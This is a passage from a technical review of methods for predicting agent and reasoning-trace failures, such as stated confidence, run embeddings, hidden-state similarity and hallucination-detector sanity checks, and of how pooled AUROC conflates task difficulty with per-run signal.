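Some of these problems come from how researchers evaluate the scores. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show how much these evaluation choices matter. They had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that its final answer would be right. They compared these reports with two baselines, one fitted only to the step number and one that also used the total number of steps in the finished run.

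| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.591 | 0.125 | 0.251 |
| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.588 | 0.028 | 0.229 |
| Product of the step confidences so far | 0.630 | 0.084 | 0.226 |
| Step number | 0.562 | 0.046 | 0.228 |
| Step number and final length | 0.645 | 0.097 | 0.204 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The agent's stated probability ranked runs a little better than the step number did, but its probabilities were less accurate. Only the product of the step confidences ranked runs clearly better than the step number. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of the agent's confidence scores had clearly worse Brier scores than the step number.

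The choice of length baseline changes the conclusion. The baseline that uses a run's final length has the best AUROC in the table, but that length is unknown during the run and partly reveals the outcome. The agent succeeded on 77% of the runs that took three steps and 13% of those that reached the limit of six, many of which never gave an answer. Comparing the agent's confidence with this baseline would suggest that the confidence is worthless. A monitor that works during a run should instead have to outperform a baseline that uses the current step number. Scores computed after a run has finished, such as action consistency, can fairly be compared with its full length.

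Averaging over all steps also hid large errors that partly cancelled each other. The agent's stated probability was on average 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. Recalibration reduced the overall calibration error to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but left the overconfidence in the late steps almost unchanged. Few runs reached the late steps, so those figures are imprecise, but the shift from underconfidence to overconfidence appeared in all 5,000 resamplings of the runs. Someone who used the recalibrated score to decide when to step in would be misled most in the longest runs, which were also the most likely to fail.

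## Embedding whole agent runs

Bouchard and Chauhan's action scores use only the type of each step, so they leave out what the agent entered into a tool and what the tool returned. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) include both by embedding the text of every action and observation. They then use the resulting series of vectors for each run to predict whether it succeeded.

### From a run to a probability

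On τ²-bench, one step is one turn by the agent. The action text contains the agent's message and any tool call with its arguments, but not the agent's written reasoning. The observation text contains the tool's result or the customer's reply. A fixed text encoder turns each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, so a run of 20 steps gives 40 vectors.

The simplest way to use the vectors is to average them into one vector per run and train a standard classifier on it. Gill and colleagues also try joining each action vector to the vector of the observation that follows. They then sort similar steps from all the runs of a task into clusters. A run becomes a sequence of cluster numbers, such as 4, 4, 7, 2, and a classifier learns which clusters, or short sequences of clusters, are associated with success. Both approaches need a new classifier for every task.

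Their own method, a small neural network called Precog-RM, learns from many tasks at once. It shrinks each vector to 128 numbers, passes them all through a two-layer transformer (the type of network that language models use), and averages the outputs into one vector $\mathbf z$ for the run. For a new task, the tester supplies a few runs with known outcomes. The average of the successful runs is the success prototype $\mathbf c_+$, and the average of the failed runs is the failure prototype $\mathbf c_-$. The predicted probability of success is a softmax over the distances $d$ from the new run to the two prototypes:

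$$\hat p(\text{success})=\frac{e^{-d(\mathbf z,\mathbf c_+)}}{e^{-d(\mathbf z,\mathbf c_+)}+e^{-d(\mathbf z,\mathbf c_-)}}.$$

Suppose the run vectors have only two dimensions. Two successful runs lie at (0, 0) and (0, 2), so the success prototype is (0, 1). Two failed runs lie at (3, 1) and (5, 1), so the failure prototype is (4, 1). A new run at (1.5, 1) is 1.5 from the success prototype and 2.5 from the failure prototype. The exponentials are $e^{-1.5}\approx0.223$ and $e^{-2.5}\approx0.082$, so the probability of success is $0.223/0.305\approx0.73$.

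Like the distance score for written traces, this score depends only on the difference between the two distances. A run at distances of 11.5 and 12.5 would therefore also get 0.73, although it resembles none of the labelled runs.

Training repeats this comparison on tasks with known outcomes and adjusts the network so that runs are closer to the prototype for their outcome. The network still needs the labelled runs for a new task, but it doesn't need further training.

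### How well outcomes separate

The tests used τ²-bench, the multi-turn part of BFCLv3 (an earlier version of the tool-calling benchmark BFCL-v4), and AgentClinic. In AgentClinic, the model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. Three models ran each selected task 50 times. Gill and colleagues evaluated only tasks on which a model succeeded at least five times and failed at least five times, and they held out a third of the tasks for testing.

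Each per-task classifier learned from about 33 of a task's runs and predicted the rest. Precog-RM used the same 33 runs as its labelled examples. These are the AUROCs, calculated within each task and then averaged over tasks:

| Benchmark | Model | Test tasks | Best per-task classifier | Precog-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3-Next-80B | 38 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
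| τ²-bench | GPT-5-mini | 41 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| BFCLv3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 | 0.857 | 0.876 |
| BFCLv3 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 40 | 0.926 | 0.923 |
| BFCLv3 | GPT-5-mini | 20 | 0.948 | 0.873 |
| AgentClinic | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 0.773 | 0.777 |
| AgentClinic | Qwen3-Next-80B | 13 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| AgentClinic | GPT-5-mini | 13 | 0.772 | 0.781 |

The middle column shows the score of the best of five classifiers in each row. Choosing the best each time inflates the scores very little. Their mean over the nine rows is 0.877, compared with 0.867 for one of the five, a support vector machine on the averaged vectors.

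Like the within-question AUROCs for reasoning traces, these AUROCs give no credit for recognising easy tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such credit can inflate a pooled AUROC for agents. An agent solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A score that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but exactly 0.50 within either task. In the paper's large collections of repeated runs, a score of this kind reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945.

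Within-task AUROCs also leave out every task that an agent always fails. DeepSeek-V3.2 had mixed outcomes on only 94 of the 200 τ²-bench tasks in the study, so the results don't cover the other 106.

### Is this uncertainty, or a record of the outcome?

A classifier can reach a high AUROC on complete runs without detecting uncertainty. On τ²-bench, the action texts include the tool calls that mostly decide the grade. If the right date for a flight is 14 May, a classifier with 33 labelled runs can learn that runs with a tool call for 15 May fail. It would then be detecting the wrong outcome rather than the agent's uncertainty.

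Observations can also reveal the outcome directly. A tool may return an error message, or a customer may complain that the refund hasn't arrived. Classifiers that used only the averaged observations reached 0.870 to 0.900 on τ²-bench, close to the 0.890 to 0.928 for actions and observations together. Some of this signal may come from subtler differences between runs, but the study doesn't separate these from such obvious signs. One way to separate them would be to cut each run just before its first error message or database change.

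Gill and colleagues removed the step containing the answer from only one benchmark, AgentClinic, which has the lowest scores. They also kept only the AgentClinic cases where the success rate fell by more than ten points when the model couldn't order tests. In most of the cases they excluded, the model could often reach the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge, so the interview had little effect on whether it was right.

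They then tested how far the interview determines the diagnosis. For 200 runs per model, they restored the conversation up to the last turn and had the model diagnose the patient ten more times:

| Model | Same grade all ten times | Right 20% to 80% of the time | Highest achievable AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 61% | 17% | 0.948 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% | 0.887 |
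| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% | 0.994 |

The middle column contains clear cases of uncertainty that a single diagnosis does not show, but that resampling ten short continuations from one point in the run reveals. Such cases had nearly disappeared with GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent of the four models. The last column gives the AUROC obtained by scoring each run by its own share of right diagnoses. No score based on the interview could be expected to beat this AUROC. The classifiers fall well short of it, so randomness in the last step explains only part of their poor performance on AgentClinic.

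The order of the steps mattered very little. When Gill and colleagues gave Precog-RM the position of each step, its AUROC on one set of held-out tasks fell from 0.906 to 0.814. Shuffling the steps then changed it only to 0.811, so the network wasn't using their order. The final version treats a run as an unordered collection of actions and observations, although the paper describes runs as paths.

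Precog-RM's one large defeat, on BFCLv3 with GPT-5-mini, is weak evidence that order matters. Gill and colleagues attribute the defeat to order because a classifier that uses pairs of consecutive clusters scored 0.948. But the support vector machine on averaged vectors, which also discard order, scored 0.927 on the same tasks.

Run length could still explain part of the signal. Averaging hides the number of steps, but if an agent repeats a failed search ten times, that search will dominate the average. The study has no length baseline, though it would be easy to add one that compares step counts within each task.

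### Does the written reasoning add anything?

Gill and colleagues left out the reasoning because, in their test, it added nothing. Only one of their models, Qwen3-Next-80B, makes its reasoning available, so the test covers that model on 37 τ²-bench tasks. These are the within-task AUROCs of the best classifier of each kind:

| Text used | Averaged vectors | Clustered steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 0.910 | 0.916 |
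| Reasoning only | 0.886 | 0.790 |
| All three | 0.906 | 0.852 |

This is evidence against the view that an agent's reasoning contains a signal that its behaviour lacks. The reasoning alone did nearly as well as the actions and observations, so this isn't evidence that the reasoning is uninformative. An agent usually writes what it is about to do and then does it, so much of the same information will appear in both.

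The test was also unlikely to come out any other way, because nothing else can add much when the grade depends on the tool calls and the classifier already has them. By the same standard, the observations were redundant too, since averaged actions alone had an AUROC of 0.910. Reasoning might still help before the agent makes its decisive call, or on AgentClinic, where the model has to weigh the evidence before it answers. The drop to 0.852 with clustering may only mean that adding the reasoning made the clusters worse, since the averaged vectors show no such loss.

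### Fewer labels, new tasks and unfinished runs

Precog-RM's main advantage is that it needs few labelled runs. With one successful and one failed run per task, its AUROC was 0.871 on τ²-bench, 0.840 on BFCLv3 and 0.713 on AgentClinic. The best per-task classifiers scored 0.751, 0.729 and 0.651 with the same two runs. With eight successful and eight failed runs per task, Precog-RM reached 0.926, 0.885 and 0.805.

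These results all come from new tasks in a familiar benchmark. Precog-RM also works fairly well on new models, averaging an AUROC of 0.835 when trained only on the other two models, against about 0.86 when the tested model was included. It doesn't carry over to new benchmarks. On τ²-bench it scored 0.923 after training on τ²-bench and 0.763 after training on BFCLv3, while the same network with random, untrained weights scored 0.829. Training on BFCLv3 therefore made it worse on τ²-bench than no training, and similarity to the labelled runs already provided much of the signal.

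For unfinished runs, Gill and colleagues trained a version that predicts only when its confidence reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it made an early prediction on 45% of τ²-bench runs and was right in 84% of those cases. Stopping those runs at that point would have saved 20% of all steps. On BFCLv3, it made an early prediction on 37% of runs and was right in 90% of those cases, and stopping early would have saved 16% of steps. Lowering the threshold to 80% roughly doubled the savings, but accuracy fell to 74% on τ²-bench and 77% on BFCLv3, both below the threshold. On AgentClinic, accuracy was near chance at every threshold.

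These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how often the runs succeeded. A task could enter the test set with five successes in 50 runs, and always predicting failure on that task would be right 90% of the time. Within-task AUROC for unfinished runs would avoid this problem, but the study reports it only for complete runs.

Other evidence on early prediction is discouraging. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors, including published systems and hidden-state probes, had within-task AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. In their simulations, stopping runs early was worthwhile only once within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Precog-RM may do better because it has labelled runs of the same task, which can show that a particular action usually leads to failure in that task.

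In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much the same for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They tested five open-weight models on three benchmarks. Halfway through a run, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. Confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. It also mostly beat measures that compared eight complete runs, including semantic entropy, and it needs very little compute, so it is a strong final-answer baseline for this kind of task.

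Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. An agent's confidence in a search it later drops is only weakly related to whether its final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last switch, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. A change of direction is therefore an unreliable warning sign on these tasks, because switching was routine and sometimes led to the right answer.

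Needing labelled runs is a serious limit in ordinary use, because a customer's request rarely comes with graded earlier attempts. Reinforcement learning provides them, because it runs the same task many times and grades each attempt. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM to stop attempts early while training Qwen3-8B, and substituted the predicted results for the actual ones. One setting saved 47% of the computation, and the trained model solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after normal training and 20.8% before training. The most cautious setting saved 10% with no visible drop in performance.

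### Similar hidden states at the same step

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, avoid labels by comparing unlabelled runs with one another. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each by searching for documents. At every step $s$, they recorded the hidden state $\mathbf h$ at the last token that the agent wrote, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ runs:

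$$\mathrm{Sim}^{(s)}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(\mathbf h_i^{(s)},\mathbf h_j^{(s)}\big).$$

Mehta and Datta call a high score *representational commitment*, meaning that the runs have settled into a similar internal state. This score can be computed only for a group of runs, whereas hidden-state probes score one trace at a time.

They compare it with how much the finished runs differ, measured mainly by the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. Runs of 4, 5 and 6 steps have a variability of 0.2, and runs of 2, 5 and 8 steps have 0.6. Questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs:

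| Model | Benchmark | Step | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 3 | −0.83 |

They looked for the effect at many steps and layers, so the reported sizes are probably too large. The direction is more reliable because they fixed it before testing the other models and the other benchmark. The first correlation also remains statistically significant after correction for all 55 combinations of step and layer in the original search.

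Part of the correlation may arise from when runs end. At step 4, 94 of the 100 HotpotQA questions still had at least two runs to compare, but only 65 did at step 5, which means many runs ended around then. An agent giving its answer probably has a different hidden state from one still searching. Low similarity at step 4 could then just mean that the runs are ending at different times, which is what the variability measure counts.

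#### The part played by shared evidence

Runs that retrieve the same documents will tend to have similar hidden states and to behave alike afterwards. Mehta and Datta tested this by using TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones, to compare the text retrieved in different runs. The similarity of the retrieved text had a correlation of −0.63 with variability, compared with −0.35 for hidden states. Once they controlled for text similarity, the correlation for hidden states was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. On these questions, the retrieved text would have given a tester better predictions of variability than hidden states, without requiring access to the model's weights.

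An experiment with added prompts also supports this. At step 3, Mehta and Datta either told the agent to commit to a strategy, gave it a neutral message of the same length, or added nothing. The neutral message, which was shared across runs, raised the similarity of the hidden states from 0.922 to 0.979, but the variability of the agent's behaviour also rose slightly, from 0.112 to 0.132. The instruction to commit lowered variability to 0.095. This was a clear improvement on the neutral message, but not on the unmodified agent after correction for multiple tests, and accuracy didn't improve.

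#### Settled is not the same as correct

The measure doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 on 62 questions that the agent usually got right, and 0.932 on 21 questions that it usually got wrong while mostly giving the same answer. The difference isn't statistically significant, and a useful measure would have scored the wrong answers lower. Similarity also had no clear relation to whether the answers agreed, and it was not linked to variability on hard questions (−0.02, against −0.57 on easy ones). Mehta and Datta conclude that the score detects settling rather than correctness, and can't show whether an agent settled too early.

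The same caution applies to the detection results, because the classifier predicts which questions will have variable runs, not which answers will be wrong. It separated the most variable fifth of questions from the least variable fifth with an AUROC of 0.97 using ten runs and 0.81 using three, but this test excluded the questions in between. When all the questions were split at the median, similarity at layer 40 scored only 0.55 for Llama but 0.86 for Qwen. Llama's best score, 0.85, came from the main directions in which the hidden states vary, and those align closely with the difference between easy and hard questions.

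The agent's behaviour may be more useful than its hidden states. On the 21 questions with consistent wrong answers, the average variability in step counts was 0.235, about twice the 0.112 on questions the agent usually got right. We would expect this if trajectories reveal uncertainty that final answers hide, since the answers mostly agree while the runs behind them differ. Mehta and Datta mention the result only in passing. It rests on few questions, answers counted as consistent if only 60% of them agreed, and the agent may simply search less regularly on harder questions. Comparing equally difficult questions with unanimous answers would show whether the difference is real.

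### How abstract the reasoning is

Two papers presented at ICML 2026 return to the agent's written reasoning but measure only one property of it. In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin score each piece of reasoning by its *semantic level of detail*, from broad ("find out why the login fails") to narrow ("line 42 compares a string with a number"). The shape of the resulting time series might show, for example, an agent getting lost in details before it has a plan.

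They obtain the scores in three ways: from a classifier trained on text embeddings, from the position of an embedding along a line between broad and narrow text, and from a language model that compares two pieces at a time. The companion paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, relies on the comparisons. It fits a score $\theta$ to each piece with a Plackett–Luce model, which for two pieces is

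$$P(i\text{ ranks above }j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

If broader pieces rank higher, a piece with a score of 2 should beat one with a score of 0 in 88% of comparisons.

A classifier that used the shape of the series predicted failures of SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs, with an AUROC of 0.89. If that figure pools runs from different tasks, as is common, some of it could come from differences in task difficulty. The results on a set of science olympiad problems are more persuasive. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted each problem five times, and using the classifier to reject weak attempts raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%. This closed 39.5% of the gap to a perfect selector, which implies that at least one of the five attempts was right on about 83% of the problems. The classifier also beat trace length at every level of coverage, though a vote among the five answers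 would be a harder baseline than trace length.

These results are consistent with the test in which adding reasoning to actions and observations didn't improve predictions, because reasoning alone also predicted well in that test. But Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin report that the signal failed on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond and on traces from Qwen3-30B.

It is also unclear how well the embedding-based scores capture abstraction. A project page, *Semantic Level of Detail in LLM Representations* (2026), describes a classifier that classes passages from scientific papers as broad, intermediate or detailed. Its labels came from the papers' structure, with introductions counted as broad and methods as detailed. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.72 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but this fell to 0.40 when the project controlled for each passage's section.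 Much of what the classifier learned was therefore how different sections are written. Retraining it on a language model's judgements raised the score to 0.754, so the embeddings probably contain some information about abstraction.

As a simple measure of instability, the same project measured how often the reasoning jumped from one level of detail to another in 2,000 reasoning traces from Claude Haiku. This frequency had a correlation of 0.003 with whether the answer was right.

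## Checking whether a score reads the reasoning or the answer

A score can use a whole trace as input and still get most of its signal from the final answer. This may be true of several methods described in earlier sections, including the classifier that reads token confidence near the end of a trace and the probes that read hidden states just before the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to test for this.

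### Editing the end of the trace

Both tests change only how a trace ends. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one, stated in the same wording every time. REMOVE deletes the steps that state the final answer. Each trace keeps its original label, so one that led to a wrong answer still counts as wrong after the edit.

Suppose the right answer is 18, but a trace adds two numbers wrongly and ends with "Final Answer: 12". FORCE changes the last line to "Final Answer: 18", and REMOVE deletes that line. The faulty addition remains in both versions. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that a score that depends on the reasoning should still distinguish the edited trace from a correct one.

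The study tested eight scores on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, BBH-Tracking (tracking objects as people swap them) and CausalT5K (judging whether claims about cause and effect are valid). Five models (Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama-3-70B, Nemotron-30B and Amazon's Nova Pro) wrote ten traces for each question.

### RACE, a score that combines reasoning and answers

Most of the eight scores compare sampled responses and make no special claim about reasoning. RACE does. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, designed it for cases where the answers agree but the reasoning behind them doesn't. It uses one greedy response and several sampled ones. A small language model first condenses each trace to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four parts, and a higher total means that the greedy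 answer is more likely to be wrong:

$$S_{\mathrm{RACE}}=S_{AA}+S_{CC}+S_{CA}+S_{Coh}.$$

- $S_{AA}$ is a version of semantic entropy, computed from the sampled answers.
- $S_{CC}$ measures how strongly the sampled traces contradict the steps of the greedy trace, with more weight on steps that matter more to the answer.
- $S_{CA}$ is the average token entropy of the sampled answers when a model has just read the greedy trace. It is high when the trace doesn't lead to those answers.
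- $S_{Coh}$ is the share of entities, such as people and places, that appear in the full greedy trace but not in the condensed one.

Suppose the greedy trace has two steps with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the sampled traces contradict them with average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. Then $S_{CC}$ is 0.45. If the full trace mentions 20 entities and the condensed one leaves out five, $S_{Coh}$ is 0.25.

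On HotpotQA, RACE had AUROCs of 0.776 to 0.810 with five open reasoning models, compared with 0.742 to 0.782 for its answer part alone. Removing the answer part lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.022, which suggests that the reasoning supplies most of the signal. But the rest of RACE still uses the answers, because the model that condenses a trace also receives the answer, and $S_{CA}$ is calculated on the sampled answers. FORCE and REMOVE are a more direct check.

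These are some of the AUROCs after each edit:

| Score | Model | Benchmark | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Gemma-3-27B | GPQA Diamond | 0.243 | 0.590 |
| RACE | Gemma-3-27B | BBH-Tracking | 0.762 | 0.547 |
| RACE | Nemotron-30B | BBH-Tracking | 0.276 | 0.762 |
| RACE | Nova Pro | MATH-500 | 0.734 | 0.722 |
| Semantic entropy | Nemotron-30B | MATH-500 | 0.500 | 0.797 |
| TRACT | Nemotron-30B | BBH-Tracking | 0.841 | 0.841 |
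| TRACT | Nova Pro | BBH-Tracking | 0.446 | 0.446 |

In the first row, once every answer was correct, RACE rated the wrong trace as more reliable than the right one in about three quarters of pairs. A result so far below 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 198 questions. On BBH-Tracking, the two edits had opposite effects for Gemma and Nemotron. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, RACE averaged 0.53 under FORCE and 0.60 under REMOVE. Zollicoffer and colleagues conclude that RACE responds more to how the answer appears than to stable evidence in the reasoning.

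Some of this weakness may come from the change of task. Wang, Su and colleagues built RACE for factual questions with short answers and trained its condensing model on such questions. Multiple-choice letters and solutions to mathematics problems are quite different from those short answers.

### TRACT, a score based on word counts

Zollicoffer and colleagues also propose their own score, TRACT, which needs no token probabilities, embeddings or second model. It assumes that good reasoning settles and bad reasoning wanders, and it looks for signs of this in 11 simple features of the ten traces:

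| Group | Signs of a wrong answer | Signs of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Many question marks per step; many words per step; many steps no longer than the one before | |
| Structure | Hedging words that become more frequent; an unusually high number of steps in one trace; step lengths that become more irregular | Many steps with a colon; one long, concentrated step |
| Content | Little word overlap between traces at their midpoints; little overlap between their last steps; the same capitalised words in consecutive steps | |

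TRACT rescales the features, limits extreme values, and adds them with fixed weights of equal size within each group. It always counts the structure group in full. It multiplies the other two groups by $1-\alpha$, where

$$\alpha=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\bar w-28)^2}{100}\right)$$

and $\bar w$ is the average number of words per step. At 28 words per step, $\alpha$ is 1 and the two groups count for nothing. At 18 words they get 63% of their weight, and at 8 words 98%. The aim is to ignore these cues when a model writes in flowing prose, where a question mark may be part of a careful explanation. But the formula is symmetrical, so at 48 words per step, which is even more like prose, the two groups also get 98% of their weight.

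TRACT's AUROC on BBH-Tracking was 0.841 for Nemotron-30B but 0.446 for Nova Pro, slightly worse than guessing. Over the 20 combinations, it averaged 0.67 under FORCE and 0.68 under REMOVE, compared with 0.57 and 0.60 for the best of the other scores. So counts of words and punctuation can predict errors moderately well on some tasks, but the AUROCs were published without confidence intervals.

### Problems with the two tests

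Some scores fail FORCE by construction. Exact-match agreement is the share of sampled answers that are identical to the original answer. When FORCE makes all the answers the same, every question gets the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Exact-match agreement and semantic entropy both scored 0.500 in all 20 combinations, which confirms that they measure answers, as designed. The test is informative only for scores that are supposed to measure something else.

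FORCE can also mislead about scores that compare the reasoning with the answer. After the edit, the trace that reached 12 ends with 18, so its reasoning no longer supports its answer. Correct traces have no such mismatch, so a detector that checks for one could have a higher AUROC under FORCE because it reads the reasoning. A change in AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a detector reads only the answer.

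TRACT is stable partly because it discards announcement steps before computing features, which leaves the edits little to change. FORCE and REMOVE gave identical results in 12 of the 20 combinations. On MATH-500, however, TRACT's AUROC for gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.813 with unmodified traces to 0.694 under FORCE and 0.697 under REMOVE. For Nemotron-30B, it fell from 0.764 to 0.671 and 0.627. These numbers shouldn't have moved if TRACT's filter had caught every announcement, so some of its performance on mathematics probably came from answers that the filter missed.

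#### Answers that survive deletion

REMOVE searches for phrases such as "Final Answer:" and "The answer is". The result often appears earlier in a trace, in a step such as "so the total is 18", which REMOVE leaves in. One of TRACT's features compares the words in the traces' last remaining steps, so it could in effect be measuring how much the answers agree.

Suppose ten traces for one question end with "so the total is" followed by a number. Two of these steps with different numbers share four of their six distinct words, so the distance between them is 0.33. If seven traces end in 18, two in 12 and one in 20, then 23 of the 45 pairs differ and the average distance is 0.17. If all ten traces for another question end in 18, the average is 0. The feature would rank these two questions in the same order as self-consistency does. TRACT's content group by itself had an average AUROC of 0.803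 on MATH-500, which is the kind of result we would expect if the last steps contain the answers.

The results for semantic entropy also fit this explanation. On MATH-500 it rose from 0.500 under FORCE to 0.774 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.797 for Nemotron-30B under REMOVE. Semantic entropy is designed to compare answers and should perform poorly without them, so the deletion may well have left many of them in place.

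Two papers use stricter methods. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tests whether each step alone is enough to produce the final answer and deletes the steps that are, including those that give the result without announcing it as the answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), a study of reasoning models with some of their weights removed, searches the whole reasoning for boxed values and statements of the answer. Many of the traces graded as wrong contained the right answer somewhere, so removing answers from only the last few lines isn't enough.

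#### Damaging the reasoning instead

A score can pass both tests even if it doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. For example, a count of the words in the first step would pass, because neither edit changes it. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the tests as necessary checks and accept that passing them is no guarantee.

The missing test is to damage the reasoning and keep the answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) does this for language models that judge written solutions. One of its edits deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the correct answer back at the end. Another changes only the final answer. A third replaces the correct value with the same wrong number wherever it occurs, so the reasoning and the answer still agree. If a judge rejects a solution after the first edit, the damaged reasoning must have caused the rejection, because the answer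 is still right. The same edits would work for testing TRACT, RACE or a score based on embeddings.

#### Which gain the combined scores measure

Zollicoffer and colleagues also combined TRACT with each of the other scores in a classifier, using unmodified traces. The best combination for each model had an average AUROC 0.05 to 0.20 higher than TRACT alone. These gains come from adding another score to TRACT, so they don't measure how much TRACT would improve an answer-only score, which is what the prediction question depends on.

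The paper's appendix lists scores for TRACT alone and with each partner, but not for the partners alone. The largest gain was for Nova Pro, where adding exact-match agreement raised the average from 0.591 to 0.791, but TRACT added nothing if agreement alone scored 0.79. Bold type marks combinations that beat both of their components, which can show that TRACT helped in a particular case but not by how much.

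Some of the combined results look unreliable. For Nova Pro on BBH-Tracking, TRACT combined with a measure of embedding similarity scored 0.201, far below chance. A fitted classifier shouldn't do this badly, because it can reverse a score that ranks answers in the wrong order. The most likely cause is that Nova Pro gave too few right or too few wrong answers to fit the classifier properly.

### Scores that measure only difficulty

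Neither test controls for question difficulty. This is a particular problem for TRACT, which gives each question one score, based on all ten traces, and uses it to predict the outcome of one response. Its AUROC only compares different questions, so TRACT could get a high AUROC by identifying hard questions.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' example of two software tasks showed that difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Less extreme differences are enough. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 30% of the time, and a score shows only which half a question belongs to. Of all the right answers, 75% come from the easy half. Of all the wrong answers, 87.5% come from the hard half. A random pair of one right and one wrong answer therefore has a 65.6% chance of being in the correct order. The two come from the same half in another 31.3% of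 pairs, which are ties and get half credit:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=0.656+\tfrac12(0.313)\approx0.81.$$

Within each question, its AUROC is again 0.5.

Pooling questions can also hide the fact that a score reads the reasoning. Suppose 100 such questions with ten attempts at each produce 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. These make 240,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, of which about 1,500 compare two attempts at the same question. Ordering all 1,500 correctly, rather than at chance, would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.003.

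Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. Many studies use one trace per question, which makes $\lambda$ zero.

#### How large the effect is in practice

To test how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut scored each attempt by the share of other attempts at the same problem that were right. This score doesn't use the attempt's own trace, but it requires the answer key, so it isn't a usable predictor. Its AUROC was 0.873 on 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 published for hidden-state probes, and 0.917 on GPQA Diamond questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B.

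Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a solution, and tested it on a distilled 7B DeepSeek model with 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled, but 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) within problems, measured on the 22 whose outcomes varied enough. A second probe, trained after removing each problem's average hidden state, did no better at the fourth token and reached only 0.556 at the thirty-second. The drop from pooled to within-problem AUROC is stronger than the one He and colleagues found when they compared traces of the same question.

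Token probabilities also lose much of their signal when the traces being compared answer the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested five reasoning models on AIME and GPQA Diamond. One of their measures is the gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the trace. It ordered 80.1% of pairs from different questions correctly, but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Because 99% of the pairs came from different questions, the pooled AUROC of 0.799 barely reflects the weaker result. The signal within questions came mostly from the end of the trace, and for four of the five models, scoring the answer's own tokens worked best.

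A score that detects difficulty can still be useful. Zhou and colleagues used the first 1,000 tokens of each response to decide how many more to sample. Their method used 82% fewer tokens than sampling 256 responses to every question, and accuracy under majority voting fell by only 0.3 points.

#### What remains within a question

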